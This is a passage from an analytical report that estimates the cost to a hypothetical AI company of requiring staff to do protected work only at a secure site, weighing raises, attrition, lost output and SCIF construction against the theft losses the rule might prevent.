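Staff who resent an on-site rule could become a security risk. The government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce cites "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behavior and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. This is a reason to take grievances seriously, but it does not establish that a stricter workplace causes theft or that most unhappy employees would steal. The documents in the Ding and Li cases describe outside job offers but no complaints about working conditions.

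Turnover is a more concrete concern because people often take material when they are about to leave. Li allegedly copied files three days before resigning, and Ding downloaded stolen files to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning. Each departure caused by the on-site rule creates another opportunity for theft.

To reduce theft overall, the rule must provide enough protection to outweigh this effect. Suppose 100 employees normally leave a company each year, and the rule raises departures by 14 percent, the increase found after office mandates at large technology and finance firms. If everyone who leaves is equally likely to take secrets, the rule would have to cut the risk per departure by 12 percent to keep the expected number of thefts the same. If anger made the 14 extra leavers twice as likely to steal as the rest, the rule would have to cut the risk by 22 percent.

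A rule that kept protected files on machines that never left the site or connected to the internet would probably work better, because it would block the methods used in both the Ding and Li cases. If the company only required people to use the same internet-connected laptops at a guarded desk, the extra departures could cancel out much of the benefit.

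## A worked estimate for an AI company

An AI company can add up what an on-site-only rule costs in pay, departures, output and buildings, then compare the total with the theft losses the rule would prevent. For a hypothetical company with 1,000 people under the rule, the middle estimate is $231 million a year if the company fully compensates them for the days they can no longer work from home, or $119 million a year if it gives no raise and replaces the people who leave.

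### The formula

yearly cost = N × (w + a × R + q) + S + p × L

| Term | Meaning | Unit | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | People under the rule | people | 1,000 |
| w | Extra pay | dollars per person per year | $126,000, or 0 with no raise |
| a | Extra attrition | departures per person per year | 0.014, or 0 with a full raise |
| R | Replacement cost | dollars per departure | $1 million |
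| q | Output lost (negative if output rises) | dollars per person per year | $75,000 |
| S | Site costs | dollars per year | $27 million |
| p | Chance of a closure | probability per year | 0.02 |
| L | Cost of a closure | dollars per closure | $154 million |

The raise (w) and the extra departures (a) are alternative costs of the same harm, so an estimate should not include both in full. A company could also give half the raise. If that prevented half the extra departures, the company would pay $63 million in raises and $7 million in replacement costs.

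R and q overlap in a similar way. Most estimates of replacement cost already include a new hire's slow start, so q should cover only the people who stay.

### The invented company

We assume the company has 1,000 people in scope, average pay of $1 million including equity, and annual attrition of 10 percent. We also assume that each person works at home two days a week and would lose both days, that everyone already lives near the site, and that each person's work is worth what they are paid.

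The pay figure is below recent averages at two leading developers. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's cost per person at more than $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee. A few large awards can pull up an average, so the typical employee may get less.

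The 14 percent relative rise in departures found after office mandates at technology and finance firms would mean 114 departures a year instead of 100. If replacing each of the 14 additional people costs a year's pay, the company loses $14 million a year.

### What it costs to replace someone

Published estimates of the cost of replacing an employee range from a few weeks' pay to more than two years' pay, mainly because they count different things. *There Are Significant Business Costs to Replacing Employees* (Center for American Progress) reviewed 30 case studies from 11 papers and found a median cost of 21 percent of annual salary, excluding executives and physicians. The highest figure, for a senior position, was 213 percent. Only two of the papers counted indirect costs such as mistakes by new staff and lost knowledge, so the median is probably too low for research jobs.

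Swiss company data include more of those costs. In *Hiring costs and labor market tightness*, Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser (2018) estimate that hiring a skilled worker costs about 16 weeks' wages on average. The search accounted for only 21 percent of that. The rest came from training, low early output and the time colleagues spent helping, which a company would miss if it counted only recruiters' fees and interview time. For someone earning $1 million a year, 16 weeks' pay is about $308,000, of which the search is about $65,000.

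Each additional hire also tends to cost more than the one before. Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012), in *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, found average costs of 10 to 17 weeks' wages, depending on company size, but up to 24 weeks for an additional hire. The higher figure is more relevant here because the 14 replacements come on top of normal hiring. At 24 weeks' wages each, they would cost about $6.5 million.

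Gallup, which advises employers on keeping staff, estimates that replacing an employee costs 80 percent of salary for technical professionals and about 200 percent for leaders and managers. The economist Yu explains that such figures are hard to verify because turnover may reduce productivity, but low productivity also causes people to leave.

Researchers can avoid that problem by studying deaths, which have nothing to do with how well a team was working. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) examined what happened to US inventors after a co-inventor died early. Eight years later, the survivors' earnings were 4 percent lower and their patents, weighted by citations, were 15 percent lower. The effect came from close-knit teams whose members had become more valuable to each other over time. If a departing AI researcher had five such colleagues and each produced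 15 percent less, the combined loss would equal three-quarters of one person's output. The loss could be smaller than after a death, because a researcher who joins a rival may still answer occasional questions.

A year's pay is a reasonable middle estimate of the cost of replacing an AI researcher. It is higher than the Swiss figures and Gallup's estimate for technical staff because the people who leave over a mandate tend to be senior and may take years of shared experience with them. The low case uses 16 weeks' pay and the high case two years'.

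### What the building costs

Advisers to defense contractors quote broadly similar prices for SCIFs. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives around $500 per square foot for larger facilities and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) gives $350 to $1,000.

These prices understate the cost of a whole building. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) describes a 760,000-square-foot NSA building at Fort Meade, Maryland, built entirely to SCIF standards. The operations building costs $751 per square foot. Parking, utilities, supervision and other items bring the request to $885 million, or about $1,160 per square foot, and equipment costs another $193.5 million.

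An entire campus can cost even more. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's new site in St. Louis cost $1.7 billion and took more than ten years, according to the U.S. Army's *Charting the course*. The City of St. Louis' *Next NGA West* puts the staff at 3,150, so the site cost about $540,000 per person. That price includes two parking garages, a visitor center and a utility plant, and an AI company in a city office could do without much of this.

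The main building in St. Louis has about 226 square feet per employee. At that density, the invented company would need 226,000 square feet, which would cost $113 million at $500 per square foot, $170 million at $751, or $263 million at $1,160. Spread over ten years without interest, that is about $11 million, $17 million or $26 million a year.

Some of this would not be an extra cost if the company needed new offices anyway. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) separates the cost of security by starting with the cost of an ordinary office and adding percentages for the size of the secure area, the threat, shielding and location. In its example of a 7,500-square-foot facility in the United States, secure construction adds 80 percent to the ordinary cost and security work during construction adds 90 percent. The secure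 space costs 2.7 times as much as an ordinary office, so security makes up about 63 percent of the total. The guidance expired in 2014 and its dollar amounts are out of date, but a company could apply the method to current prices.

The example also assumes that running the site costs $10 million a year, made up of $3 million for guards, alarms and inspections and $7 million for night cover. About 13 people can staff three posts around the clock, and the company counts half their pay plus a small night-shift premium as the extra cost of night cover. Total site costs come to $21 million, $27 million or $36 million a year.

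Building and accrediting a secure facility could take longer than the company can wait. Plante Moran puts government accreditation at six to 18 months, on top of planning and construction, and Area Development warned that it could lengthen to 24 to 36 months. Construction of the NSA building began in July 2024 and is due to take more than four years. A company that accredited its own space could avoid waiting for a government official, but it would still have to wait for construction. Contractors can sometimes rent SCIF space, but Area Development says providers are few and prices are high.

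### Low, middle and high cases

The pay figures use survey and job-choice estimates of how much pay workers would give up to work remotely. These estimates imply raises of 5.6, 12.6 and 28 percent to compensate workers for losing two days at home. The trials and pandemic studies support a range for output from an 8 percent gain to a 6 percent loss, with no change as the middle estimate.

For device rules, the high case counts all 32 minutes a day spent on trips to check phones (6.7 percent of the day), and the middle case counts only the net loss of 12 minutes (2.5 percent). The low case assumes that a phone room next door removes the net loss.

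The estimate also includes the loss of protected work that people now do at home in the evenings and at weekends. The low case assumes that people move all of this work into the office day. The middle case assumes an average loss of 5 percent, which is roughly what would result if a third of the staff each lost ten of their 70 weekly hours. The high case assumes a loss of 10 percent.

If people can do a fifth of their work at home, the company loses eight weeks of output, worth $154 million, when the site shuts completely for ten weeks. It loses three weeks, worth $58 million, when staff alternate weeks on site over the same period. The low case assumes the smaller loss and a 1 percent chance of a closure each year. The middle and high cases assume the larger loss, with yearly chances of 2 and 5 percent.

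| Yearly cost, all 1,000 staff ($ million) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay | 56 | 126 | 280 |
| Change in output from losing home days | −80 | 0 | 60 |
| Time lost to device rules | 0 | 25 | 67 |
| Protected work lost after hours | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Site costs | 21 | 27 | 36 |
| Closures, averaged over the years | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total with a full raise** | **−2** | **231** | **551** |
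| Replacing 14 extra leavers, instead of extra pay | 4 | 14 | 28 |
| **Total with no raise** | **−54** | **119** | **299** |

A negative total means the rule would save the company money. The low and high totals are extremes, since they would occur only if all the inputs were favorable or all were unfavorable.

In the table, a raise costs the company $126 million and avoids $14 million in replacement costs, which seems a strong reason not to give one. But without a raise, the staff bear the loss themselves, and the company may have to raise its offers to new recruits, and then the pay of existing staff who learn about those offers. The $119 million is therefore a better estimate for the first year than for the fifth. A company could instead offer retention bonuses to the people it most needs, if it can identify them.

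### Three versions of the rule

The company could apply the rule only to the 100 people who handle model weights. Their secure area would be smaller, so the example uses $1,000 per square foot. The area would still need guards at the door and at least one person on call at night. Site costs come to about $8 million a year in all three cases.

Another version keeps all 1,000 people on site for protected work but gives them limited remote access after hours. From a company-managed laptop, they could view graphs and error messages and restart failed jobs, but could not open code or training recipes. Suppose this saves half of the after-hours work they would otherwise lose and removes the need for night cover.

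| Version of the rule ($ million a year) | Low, full raise | Middle, full raise | High, full raise | Middle, no raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | −2 | 231 | 551 | 119 |
| Only the 100 who handle weights | 5 | 28 | 59 | 17 |
| All staff, with limited after-hours access | −9 | 199 | 494 | 87 |

Applying the rule to only 100 people, a tenth of the staff, costs about an eighth as much as applying it to everyone, because spending on guards and night cover does not fall in proportion to headcount. It also leaves most know-how outside the secure area. If those 100 people work closely with colleagues who cannot enter, the estimate should also include the loss from dividing their teams, which the table leaves out.

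Limited after-hours access saves the company $32 million a year in the middle case, but it would let an attacker who controls a home laptop see some experimental results and restart jobs.

### Which inputs matter most

With a full raise, the total depends most on how much people value their home days. Going from the low to the high pay estimate, with everything else at its middle value, adds $224 million a year. The equivalent ranges are $140 million for the change in output from losing home days, $100 million for after-hours work, $67 million for device time and $15 million for the site. Even at the St. Louis campus's price per person, the building would add about $37 million a year to the middle total. With no raise, the output effect matters most, and the range for replacement costs is only $24 million.

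The ranking depends on the value of a researcher's work. If it is worth more than 1.6 times their pay, the output range becomes wider than the pay range. Average pay also affects almost every line. If it were $1.2 million, the figure reported for Anthropic, the middle total with a full raise would rise from $231 million to about $273 million.

Before it builds anything, the company can measure most of the important inputs by ending one team's remote access and keeping the team's phones in lockers for three months. The trial would understate departures, because people may tolerate restrictions for three months that they would not accept permanently.

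### When the rule pays for itself

The rule pays for itself if:

fall in the yearly chance of theft × loss from a theft > yearly cost

Suppose a theft would cost the invented company $10 billion. In the middle case, a rule for all staff would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by 2.3 percentage points to break even with a full raise, or by 1.2 points with no raise. With a full raise, the version with limited after-hours access would have to cut it by 2.0 points, and the rule for the 100 people who handle weights by about 0.3 points.

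The company then has to estimate how much the rule would reduce the chance of theft. Suppose it faces a 10 percent chance of theft each year, and a quarter of that risk comes from access at home. The rule removes that access, but half of the thieves it blocks find another way in. The chance of theft therefore falls by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth $125 million a year. That just covers the cost of the rule if the company gives staff no raise, but not if it gives them a full one.

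If cheaper measures such as managed laptops and remote screens would already provide 0.75 of those 1.25 points, the rule adds only 0.5 points, worth $50 million, and fails the test either way. A company should therefore compare the rule with the best protection available without it. It should also subtract from the rule's benefit any thefts by people who leave because of the rule.

The loss from a theft is the least certain number in the test. It depends on what the thief takes and how quickly that information becomes outdated, since rivals may discover the same method within months. It also depends on whose losses are counted. If a foreign government used a stolen model for cyberattacks, the victims would bear much of the harm, and the developer would have no financial reason to include that harm in its estimate. A rule that costs the company more than it saves the company could still be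 worthwhile for the country, which would be an argument for the government to pay part of the cost.

### Signs to track after adoption

Total departures are a poor early warning because chance alone would produce 114 or more at the invented company in about one year out of 13. The company should instead track senior exits separately, record where those people go, and compare staff under the rule with similar staff outside it. Several departures from one team within a few weeks deserve attention even if the yearly total looks normal.

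Declined offers may show a problem sooner. Suppose the company makes 150 offers a year and 80 percent of candidates accept, so it hires 120 people. If acceptance fell to 70 percent, it would need about 171 offers to hire the same number. Recruiters should ask candidates why they declined, because a rival's pay may matter more than the site. The company should also track how long it takes to fill a post and record vetting time separately, because a backlog in background checks could otherwise look like a shortage of willing candidates.

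Requests for exceptions can come before resignations, and the reasons for them matter as much as their number. If many engineers ask to restart jobs at night, limited after-hours access may help. Parents and carers who request exceptions may need phone rooms or different shifts. If the company approves a high share of requests, it is no longer fully applying the rule, so the rule's cost and security benefit would both be lower than estimated.

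To help correct the output figures, the company could also record how long failed jobs wait for someone to reach the site, how much time people spend outside the secure area, and how often they use unapproved tools to get around the rule. It needs at least several months of the same records from before the rule begins, including the evening and weekend logins that will then stop.
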